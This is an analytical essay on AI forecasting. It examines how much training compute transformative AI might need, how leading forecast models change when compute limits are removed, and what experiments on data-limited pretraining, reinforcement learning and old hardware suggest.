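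If effective compute kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, it would pass 10^35 FLOP around 2031; at a factor of 3.6, it would do so around 2036. There are reasons to expect some slowing. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips. The leading laboratories have also been expanding their compute faster than the world's total supply of AI compute has grown. Epoch AI suggests that within a few years they may use so much of that supply that they can grow only about as fast as it does. The industry is already investing nearly $1 trillion a year.

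Errors in assumed growth rates can move a forecast as much as the disagreement over whether 10^35 FLOP is enough. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, when John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030. Kokotajlo got about the same shift by raising the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough from 50% to 80%.

A high probability that 10^35 FLOP would be enough therefore supports a forecast that transformative AI will probably be possible by the time effective compute reaches that level, if suitable data and environments are available. A forecaster also needs a growth rate to estimate the date, and evidence about smaller amounts of compute to argue for an earlier one. Confidence about infinite compute does not support even the forecast for 10^35 FLOP, because someone can be certain that some finite amount would be enough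 and still think that the amount is 10^60 FLOP. Effective compute would not reach 10^60 FLOP until about 2055, even if it kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year.

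## Forecasting models with the compute limit removed

Some forecasters state their assumptions precisely enough that anyone can change one and recalculate. If we remove the compute limits from four of these forecasts and keep their other assumptions, the probability of transformative AI ranges from about 5% to 100%. The forecasters disagree about compute much less than this range suggests.

### Answers that were inputs

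Cotra's model gives 90% for unlimited compute because she reserves 10% for the possibility that the requirements exceed every anchor. Users enter this reserve directly in the model's spreadsheet, so changing it to 3% or 30% changes the result to 97% or 70%. The calculations about brains, chip prices and budgets don't affect the result. Cotra may have good reasons for choosing 90%, but the model provides no additional support for it.

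Davidson's model gives 100%, also by assumption. His report for Open Philanthropy starts from the premise that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 ideas, and lists this among the model's limitations. He mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to get from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, measured by economic value, to being able to do all of it. His best guess is that this takes 10,000 times more effective compute. At half an order of magnitude a year, that means eight years. Once he allows for AI that speeds up research, and for uncertainty about the inputs, the median is about three years. With unlimited compute it would be no time at all, since a developer could train the most capable system first. (The model ignores delays in deploying AI, so this concerns what AI could do, not how fast the economy would change.)

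A forecaster could think 10^35 FLOP isn't quite enough for full automation and still expect enormous economic effects. Davidson's median guess is that full automation requires 10^36 FLOP, and he guesses that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work requires 10,000 times less. If both guesses are right, 10^32 FLOP would be enough to train AI that could do work he values at roughly $10 trillion a year. With 10^35 FLOP, AI would be three-quarters of the way from there to full automation, counting in orders of magnitude.

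### A bell curve around 10^32 FLOP

Matthew Barnett gave a simpler distribution in Epoch AI's 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. It is centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 methods and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If we treat it as a bell curve, 10^29 FLOP is one standard deviation below the centre and has a 16% chance of being enough for transformative AI, and 10^35 is one above and has an 84% chance. Unlimited compute has a 100% chance because the shape of a bell curve rules out the possibility that no amount would be enough.

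Barnett's curve assumes better methods than Cotra's does. If methods improved threefold each year, 10^32 FLOP in 2023 achieved as much as about 3×10^33 in 2020. Shifting Barnett's curve to account for this gives a probability, with 2020 methods, of about 7% at 10^29 FLOP and 70% at 10^35, which is still 20 percentage points above Cotra's figure.

Barnett's estimate draws on a method he calls the Direct Approach, which doesn't use biology. It rests on the idea that if nobody can tell an AI's mathematics papers from papers by human mathematicians, the AI must be at least as competent as the mathematicians. The calculation has five steps.

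1. A scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller models, predicts how far a model's error will exceed the lowest possible error for a given amount of training compute.
2. This excess measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.
3. Dividing the evidence the judge needs by the evidence per token gives the length of text needed for a verdict.
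4. Human judges are less perceptive, so they need a longer text.
5. The model is good enough when that length exceeds the longest stretch of reasoning the work demands.

Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3 nats (a nat is a unit of information). If the excess is 0.001 nats per token, the judge needs about 3,000 tokens, or several pages, to reach those odds.

Barnett concludes that, with 2022 methods, less than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to imitate people over texts longer than a typical scientific paper. He calls this a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to build transformative AI that take less compute than imitating people. Unlike the 90% and 100% above, this is an argument about a particular amount of compute. But it extends a scaling law far beyond the models researchers had trained, and assumes there would be enough suitable text.

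Barnett was much less confident about dates. He gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043 and only 78% before 2100, after allowing for regulation, other delays and errors in the model. His threshold for transformative AI was a world economy at least 30% larger than its previous yearly peak, or a comparably drastic change in energy use or the human population.

### Ten conditions for 2043

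By far the lowest estimate comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Their criteria are strict. AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for at most $25 an hour, and people must already have deployed it on a large scale by 2043. They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities. They also give rougher figures for 2100.

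| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots are plentiful | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause too much delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 95% |
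| Wars do not cause too much delay | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not cause too much delay | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depressions do not cause too much delay | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |
| **All ten, with running costs and production set to 100%** | **5.4%** | **55%** |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows what happens if compute is unlimited and nothing else changes. For 2043, the two compute conditions reduce the probability by a factor of 14, and the other eight by a factor of 18.

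The 16% comes from an unusually high estimate of how much computation a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times the usual middle estimate. They add about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones, and two more because a neuron computes constantly to determine whether to fire, not just when it fires. Running a machine that powerful on 2023 chips would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Barnett estimated that the world's AI hardware in 2023 could run about 10 million human-equivalent workers at 10^15 FLOP per second each. The same hardware could run between 10 and 100 if each needed as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for the brain.

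They don't assume that AI must need as much compute as a brain. They divide the possibilities into ten ranges, each a factor of ten apart, and give each a 10% chance. In the lowest range, chips need to become ten times more cost-effective, which they think is 98% likely. The next range needs a hundredfold improvement (48%), the one after that a thousandfold (8%), and the fourth ten-thousandfold (2%). Together these give

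10% × (98% + 48% + 8% + 2%) ≈ 16%.

The ranges are so wide that borderline cases affect the answer. If an hour that costs almost exactly $25 counted as a success, the answer would be about 26%.

The 46% reflects how long it takes to build factories and power stations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AI would need between 300,000 and 30 million wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to do a tenth of the world's work, even if each chip were 100 times better than in 2023. Training the AI could take between 20,000 and a billion wafers. In 2023 Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, used about 20,000 a year.

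Affording one huge training run would not meet either condition, because the AI would still have to be cheap to run, and there would have to be enough chips to run it on a large scale. These sceptics are not especially pessimistic about the compute needed for training. They expect it to take between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP once somebody has the right algorithms, and the top of that range is Cotra's median. So someone can think transformative AI is extremely unlikely by 2043 without thinking that 10^35 FLOP is too little to train it.

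### Would the other conditions stay the same?

The 5.4% assumes that unlimited compute would leave the other eight probabilities unchanged, which is hard to believe.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance of finding the algorithms, partly because several problems that seemed easier had turned out to be hard. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but in 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. Waymo had worked on self-driving cars for 14 years without matching human drivers.

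An AI researcher who criticised the estimate pointed out that self-driving cars had very little compute by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' own standard. A self-driving car uses about 10^14 FLOP per second. If a brain does 10^20 and driving takes up 1% of that, a human driver uses 10,000 times as much compute as the car. The car's difficulties are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if compute were abundant. Sanders thought this was an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the estimate, because the cars still handled unusual situations badly.

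The same critic asked whether the 60% was the chance of having algorithms that would work with any amount of compute. Sanders said it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human job with a realistic amount of time and compute. The 60% therefore also includes a limit on compute, and removing that limit should raise the figure.

The 40% for fast learning also depends on compute, but less directly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of an AI chef that adjusts its technique after every soufflé. A faster computer wouldn't shorten the baking time. People take 20 to 30 years to learn the most complex jobs. AI might learn faster by practising in simulations, studying recordings of people at work, or running many copies that share what they learn. The critic thought that 10,000 copies learning in parallel would cut the time by at least a factor of ten, and that this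 would be enough. Sanders replied that many tasks still require slow and expensive contact with the real world.

But Sanders also said that slow learning would not be an obstacle if the AI already existed. Slow learning matters so much in the estimate because the authors expect suitable algorithms and hardware to arrive only shortly before 2043. With unlimited compute from 2023, the hardware would be available from the start, and AI could have up to 20 years to learn. Raising the learning factor to 100% increases the total from 5.4% to about 14%, and raising the algorithms factor to 100% as well increases it to 23%.

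Robots depend least on compute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the world would need about 40 million new robots a year, costing no more than about $200,000 each. A more capable AI could do more with a clumsy robot, but someone would still have to build the robots. Wars and depressions would matter less because AI would no longer depend on chip factories that they could disrupt. One of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's main worries about war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. Regulation might become more likely if AI advanced suddenly.

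Critics also objected to multiplying the factors at all. If you add five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below zero, the total has a 50% chance of being positive, because large positive numbers can offset negative ones. Multiplying the five chances of being positive would give only about 3%. Similarly, very good algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and plentiful chips can make up for poor algorithms. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that their probabilities are conditional, so they already allow for progress in one area helping another. That deals with correlation, but each condition still has to be met separately, so more compute can't compensate for worse methods as it can in Cotra's formula, F(C × A). The purpose of removing the compute limit is to examine that possibility.

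### What 10^50 FLOP would do

One participant in the discussion imagined a developer with 10^50 FLOP, a billion times the evolution anchor. The developer would train a model with more than 10^25 parameters to predict every file people have ever stored and to play every computer game at the same time, then adapt it to particular jobs with ordinary fine-tuning. The participant thought this had an 80% chance of producing human-level AI with 2023 methods, and a 50% chance even with 2013 methods. Both estimates allowed for preliminary experiments and routine adjustments but no new research.

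Sanders put the probability that such a system would work on the first try at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. To count as working, the system would have to learn skills that hardly appear in its data, not just memorise the data and exploit bugs in the games. It would also have to be able to plan a piece of work, criticise a draft and revise it.

Sanders and the participant were answering slightly different questions, because "first try" is stricter than the participant intended, but that can't explain a gap of 80 percentage points. They also disagree about whether a model that gets extremely good at prediction and games would acquire general abilities. Sanders's 0.0% seems far too confident, since GPT-4 had already learned to do a wide range of tasks from roughly this kind of training. The participant's 80% also goes well beyond the evidence, because nobody has trained a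 model with anything close to 10^50 FLOP, and stored files contain much less about some kinds of work than others.

### From 5% to 100%

| Forecast | Supposition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Unlimited compute, by 2043 | 5% |
| Davidson | 10^35 FLOP, 2020 ideas | just under 50% |
| Cotra | 10^35 FLOP, 2020 ideas | about 50% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Unlimited compute, by 2100 | 55% |
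| Barnett | 10^35 FLOP, 2020 ideas | about 70% |
| Barnett | 10^35 FLOP, 2023 ideas | 84% |
| Cotra | Unlimited compute, 2020 ideas | 90% |
| Davidson, Barnett | Unlimited compute | 100% |

Much of the range arises because people are forecasting different things. Cotra's 90% is the chance that a training run could succeed, given suitable data and environments. It doesn't depend on robots, wars or a deadline. If we multiply it by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' probabilities for robots and for avoiding the five kinds of delay, it falls to 20%. The remaining difference between 20% and 5% comes from their figures for algorithms and learning, which unlimited compute would be most likely to change.

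In a 2016 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of only 5 over a period when it fell by a factor of 20. The answers are informative about how much cheap hardware mattered in the past, but not about what unlimited compute would do. Having a quarter as much compute for each dollar is very different from having a trillion times more, and something can be essential to progress without being enough for it.

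### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecast timelines have become much shorter since 2023. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of its contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the earliest forecast among them gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

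Ege Erdil expects automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation requires more than replacing AI researchers, so the forecasts differ by less than the 13 years between 2027 and 2040.

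Barnett's curve gives a rough idea of how much of this is about the training requirement. Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 5×10^27 FLOP using 2023 methods, and the curve gives an 8% chance that this is enough for transformative AI. If effective compute kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, it would reach about 2×10^30 FLOP by the end of 2027, which raises the probability to a little over a quarter. It would then pass the median of 10^32 in 2029. At the slower rate that Cotra and Davidson expected, it would pass the median around 2033. Anyone who accepts the curve therefore needs a further reason to expect transformative AI as early as 2027 or as late as 2040.

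For the AI Futures Project, that reason is faster research. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up the work of one laboratory. Such a speedup can change a forecast a great deal. When Epoch AI ran Davidson's model in 2023, full automation came around 2040 with the effects of partial automation included and in 2053 without them.

Compute matters here too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett suggested that many better algorithms may come from experiments, or from methods that only start to work at a large scale. If so, a laboratory that gained a million AI researchers but no more chips might not progress much faster. Sanders similarly argued that once AI makes labour almost free, equipment becomes the constraint. Forecasters who agree about whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough for training can therefore still disagree by many years about how quickly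 AI can improve itself with existing chips.

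## Experiments with compute unconstrained

Researchers have begun to measure what happens when compute is unlimited, though only on a small scale. They fix the amount of data, use as much compute as helps, and estimate where performance would level off. When a language model learns from a fixed collection of text, unlimited compute helps only modestly. Compute can help far more when a computer can check the answers.

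### The part of the error that compute cannot remove

Scaling laws for language models usually have the form

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of unfamiliar text, measured in nats. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training many models. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error added by the model's finite size, and the third is the error added by finite data.

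Unlimited compute lets N grow for ever, so the second term disappears. The third stays the same unless someone finds more text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated E at 1.35, A at 205, B at 16,597, a at 0.283 and b at 0.435. For a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, these figures give

1.35 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 1.53.

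Training that model would take about 6×10^24 FLOP. With a trillion times more compute and the same text, a developer could make the model a trillion times larger, lowering the loss to 1.45. Infinite compute would lower it by less than 0.0001 more. Halving the remaining data term would take about five times as much text.

By the standard of Barnett's Direct Approach, a data term of 0.10 would let an ideal judge tell the model's writing from a person's after about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. For the judge to need several pages, the excess would have to fall to about 0.001, which would take some 4×10^16 tokens even with an infinitely large model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of DCLM-Pool, a collection of text from a public crawl of the web, as 240 trillion tokens, which is less than a hundredth of what the model would need.

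The supply of text is also growing slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the compute that developers use for pre-training (the initial training on text) grows fourfold each year. At those rates, compute would grow a trillionfold in 20 years, while the amount of web text would less than double.

These calculations are rough. Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters, and their largest dataset had 30 billion tokens. Their 95% interval for E runs from 1.0 to 1.6, a range much larger than the data term. The formula also counts each token once, but a developer with unlimited compute could train on the same text many times.

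### Two hundred million tokens

Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss they could reach by training on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute.

The experiments began with the standard practice of training on the same text several times and using a larger model. Both helped at first, but then the models overfitted, meaning they memorised the training text and got worse at predicting other text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss was 3.75, and using more compute in the same way raised it.

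The remedy was an old technique called weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. This makes it harder for a model to memorise accidental details. Developers usually set its strength at 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay, the number of passes and the learning rate all tuned for each size, larger models were consistently better, and the loss closely followed

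L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of that.

Kim and colleagues then tried ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 they had estimated for a single infinitely large model. One explanation is that each model learns different features of the text. With infinitely many such models, the estimated loss was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when each model made more passes over the data with less weight decay, even though this made the individual models worse. Finally, they let both the number of models and their size go to infinity.

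| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 3.75 | measured |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | extrapolated |
| The same, tuned for ensembles | 3.27 | extrapolated |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | extrapolated |

Weight decay and ensembles were both familiar long before 2020, so a counterfactual that freezes ideas at that date still allows them.

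### What "five times the data" means

Kim and colleagues calculated that standard practice would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to reach the same loss of 3.17. By this measure, infinite compute is equivalent to about five times the data. At 3% growth a year, the amount of text on the web would take about 56 years to increase 5.17-fold.

Kim and colleagues estimate that unlimited text would lower the loss to a minimum of about 1.9, roughly 1.8 nats below standard practice. Infinite compute removes about a third of that gap, and the rest is due to the shortage of data.

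Kokotajlo's hypothetical GPT-7 trains on 10^17 tokens of text, sound and video. If extra compute made the 240 trillion tokens in DCLM-Pool worth five times as many, they would equal 1.2×10^15 tokens, about 1% of that total. Cotra and Davidson assume that suitable data is available. A forecaster who doesn't assume this can't expect compute to make up for the whole shortage, at least through pre-training.

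Most of the factor of five doesn't depend on extrapolation. An actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as 3.75 times as much data. The rest comes from fitting curves to a few points, then fitting another curve to the limits of those curves. When Kim and colleagues repeated the single-model experiment with different random seeds, its estimated limit changed by at most 0.02.

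It is much less clear whether the factor would be the same for a large dataset. Kim and colleagues tried up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the curves for different methods kept roughly the same shape. If that continued, the factor would be about five at any scale, but a trillion tokens is about 600 times what they tested. Qin and colleagues found that repeating data helps less as models and datasets grow. By their formula, a 600-million-parameter model with 200 million tokens could gain as much from endless repetition as from 22 further datasets of the same size. With a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, endless repetition would help only as much as about 0.7 of a further dataset. That is also a very long extrapolation, and they did not test ensembles, but the result is a reason to suspect that five is too high for the largest models.

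On the other hand, five may be too low for other kinds of training. Kim and colleagues also took a pre-trained model and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

### Later attempts to lower the limit

Experiments in 2026 mostly confirm that better methods can extract more from the same text. Xu and colleagues hid random tokens from the model during part of its training. When added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that updating the model after smaller batches of text can lower the loss further.

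Another approach is to have a model rewrite the text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found that training on 32 rewritten versions of each document helped as much as having 1.48 times as much data, and that further versions would probably add little. When they instead inserted explanations between parts of each document to make one long document, the gain rose to 1.80 times and showed less sign of levelling off. However, Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the added text, was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may have come from data that the experiment was supposed to exclude. The researchers give reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation.

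In the NanoGPT Slowrun contest, entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited time and compute, and the lowest loss wins. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe a method that saves hundreds of versions of a model during training, has each learn partly from the one before, and combines their predictions. They took inspiration from Solomonoff induction, which also averages over many explanations of the same data.

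By the contest's measure, Mandal and colleagues' best result was equivalent to having 12.9 times as much data. This is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the contest measures entries against much weaker models, which reach a loss of only 4.73 on 100 million tokens. Mandal and colleagues' own model reached 3.80 after a single pass. The weaker models would need about 230 million tokens to match that, so a factor of 2.3 came from having a better model and only about 5.6 from everything that followed. The gains were also shrinking. Increasing the total from 256 passes to 960 lowered the loss only from 3.003 to 2.987.

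Xu and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt all estimates of such limits. They trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, and fitted several formulas to the same 20 results. With the standard formula, E, the error that would remain with infinite data and an infinite model, was 2.11. It was 0.31 with their own formula and 0.23 with a third. For an infinitely large model trained on a trillion tokens, the first two formulas imply losses of about 2.2 and 1.3, yet all three typically come within 0.03 of the measured losses. Their own formula fits best, because it lets a shortage of data hurt large models more than small ones, but a good fit to models with at most 1.4 billion parameters is weak evidence about infinitely large ones. We can be fairly confident that gains from a fixed amount of text diminish, but we can't be as confident about where they end.

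### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Developers can also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to study how this improves with scale. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and described the results with an S-shaped curve:

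R = R₀ + (T − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s).

R is the fraction of attempts at new problems that succeed after C units of compute, and R₀ is the fraction at the start. M is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and s controls how steep the curve is. As C goes to infinity, R approaches the ceiling, T. If s is 1, ten times M gives 91% of the possible gain and 100 times M gives 99%, so a trillion times more compute could add only the remaining 1%.

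Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely matched the next 50,000. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such predictions varies with the training problems and the subject of the test.

But the ceiling depends on the method and the model. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely. Many other adjustments made learning faster without changing the ceiling much, and some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments, reports that a larger model matched and then passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.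 Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling. A developer with unlimited compute would use all of these, so 0.61 is not an estimate of what unlimited compute could do.

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared reinforcement learning with other uses of compute. In charts that OpenAI had published, a model's score on a mathematics contest rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times more compute to answer each problem. The same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times more training. Ord estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. One reason is that a long chain of reasoning may receive only one score at the end, while pre-training corrects the model on every token.

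Laboratories had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold, which was cheap because they started with so little. Ord thought another millionfold increase would be unaffordable for the foreseeable future. In the counterfactual, a trillion times more compute would be enough for two improvements of the size a millionfold increase brings. The same compute would be enough for six improvements of that size through pre-training, if there were enough text.

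Ord's figures are rough, because the charts had no numbers on their compute axes and covered only a few orders of magnitude. Khatri and colleagues' work gives reasons to expect either less or more than two improvements. Ord's straight lines are probably the middle of an S-curve, so the gains could run out sooner, but a better method or a larger model could raise the level at which the curve flattens.

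### Many attempts at one problem

A developer can also leave the model as it is and let it try each problem many times. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Cheng and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect success on a set of puzzles called BoxNet. One model solved 3.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 34.0% within 1,024 attempts. If the model had had a 3.8% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. Its chance must have been far lower for most of the puzzles, and some may have been impossible for it.

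Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9% and 51.0%. On mathematics tests, however, it more often improved first-attempt results but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues say this happens because training makes a model favour strategies that usually work and neglect rarer ones that some problems need.

With a trillion times more compute, a model that could make 1,000 attempts at a problem could make 10^15. Suppose that a solution requires 20 separate insights and the model has a one-in-five chance of finding each. A solution turns up about once in 10^14 attempts, so the model would probably find one. If the chance of finding each insight is one in ten, a solution turns up once in 10^20 attempts, and a trillion times more compute is not enough. But if a computer can check each insight as soon as it appears, the model needs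 about ten attempts at each, or 200 in all.

All this assumes that somebody can recognise a correct answer. A common substitute is to choose the answer the model gives most often, which works only if the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer is chosen.

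An imperfect check has a similar problem. Suppose that one attempt in a million is correct, and the check accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. A million attempts would then produce, on average, one correct answer and about 1,000 wrong ones that pass the check. A trillion times more attempts would produce a trillion times more of both, leaving the proportion unchanged. This is a serious difficulty for Kokotajlo's simulated organisations, which would be selected using a score for good work, because nobody knows how to write such a score.

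### Where compute makes its own data

In games, the rules allow a perfect check of the result. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. Every game it played was new data with a correct result attached, so only time and compute limited the supply.

Formal mathematics is similar. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step, so a model can attempt any number of proofs and learn from the ones that pass. The model can also build a proof from smaller results that the computer checks separately, so it doesn't need 20 insights at once.

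The results of 2026 show how far AI can get in such a subject. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the 17-million-line Lean proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, with no human input, one of the company's models found the core algorithm behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

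These results make it very plausible that vastly more compute, even with no new data from the world, would bring enormous progress in mathematics, although a computer still can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. The results don't isolate the effect of compute, because the models and methods were improving at the same time and the models had already learned from human mathematics.

Computation alone cannot establish most facts about the world. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver. A model can produce many plausible answers, but it cannot show which is true unless existing data already settle the question or someone can simulate the liver accurately enough. Otherwise, someone has to test the drug, and faster computers do not shorten the time a liver takes to react.

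Text generated by a model can still help a model learn more from existing data. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it write more text, and trained a second model of the same size on both the original and the generated text. Although the generated text added no new information about the world, the second model reached about the same loss as they had estimated for a single infinitely large model.

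Much valuable work is harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than medicine. A programmer can run tests on software, although tests miss some errors and may not cover what the customer wanted. A manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision was good, and even then may not know why. Unlimited compute would probably transform programming sooner than management.

AI research is closer to mathematics than most sciences are, because many of its experiments run entirely on computers. A researcher with a new training method can measure its loss on text that the model hasn't seen, and a machine could run and score billions of such experiments. Kim and colleagues found their improvements this way, by measuring loss, and a much larger search would probably find better ones. There is plenty of room for improvement, since GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text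 and still could not do most jobs that people learn in one lifetime. The factor of five is therefore a limit on the methods researchers have tried so far, and unlimited compute would help them look for others. But a search scored by loss would find methods that predict text well, and researchers would still need a way to tell which of the resulting models could do useful work.

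## What past growth in compute shows

The compute used to train AI systems has already grown more than a trillionfold, though gradually. Training a network to read handwritten digits took roughly 6×10^10 FLOP in 1989, and training GPT-3 took about five trillion times as much in 2020. Methods and data also improved over those three decades, so the progress can't be attributed to compute alone. Running an old program on a modern computer and measuring how much it improves better isolates the effect of compute.

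### A digit reader from 1989

Yann LeCun and colleagues built the 1989 network to read postcodes. It was one of the first practical uses of backpropagation, the procedure still used to calculate how to correct each parameter during training. The network had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 small images, and took three days to train on a workstation.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, using similar images because the originals no longer exist. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, and the network misread 82 of 2,007 new images. The original had misread 102, but differences in the images and in details missing from the 1989 paper could easily explain the gap. The laptop was 3,000 times faster than the original computer but produced much the same network. More passes over the same images did not help much either.

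Karpathy then tried modern methods and more data.

| Methods | Training images | Errors in 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 7,291 | 82 |
| 1989 | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern | 7,291 | 32 |
| Modern | 50,000 | 24 |

The modern methods included shifting each image by a pixel to make extra examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. Training with them needed nearly four times as much computation, which would have taken about 12 days in 1989. LeCun's team could probably have trained for that long, but nobody had thought of these methods yet.

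Karpathy did not try the 1989 methods with a much larger network, though that would have been closer to a test of unlimited compute. He thought further large gains would need a larger network. But the old network already misread only 0.6% of the images it had trained on, compared with 4.1% of new ones. A larger network trained the same way would probably have memorised the 7,291 training images even more thoroughly, as Kim and colleagues' models did with their 200 million tokens of text.

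### Chess programs on old and new computers

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more careful comparison in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Chess programs have improved because the software is better, computers are faster, and programmers now design software for faster computers. Christiano suggested running a new program on an old computer and an old program on a new one. The first test measures how much better the new software plays than the old when both run on the old computer. The second also includes how well the new software has adapted to more compute.

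The blogger hippke had already done the first test in *Measuring hardware overhang*, which limited Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, to the speed of a 1994 home computer. It still played at the level of Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had needed 480 special chess chips to beat him in 1997. By this measure, better software reduced the compute needed to play at that level by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

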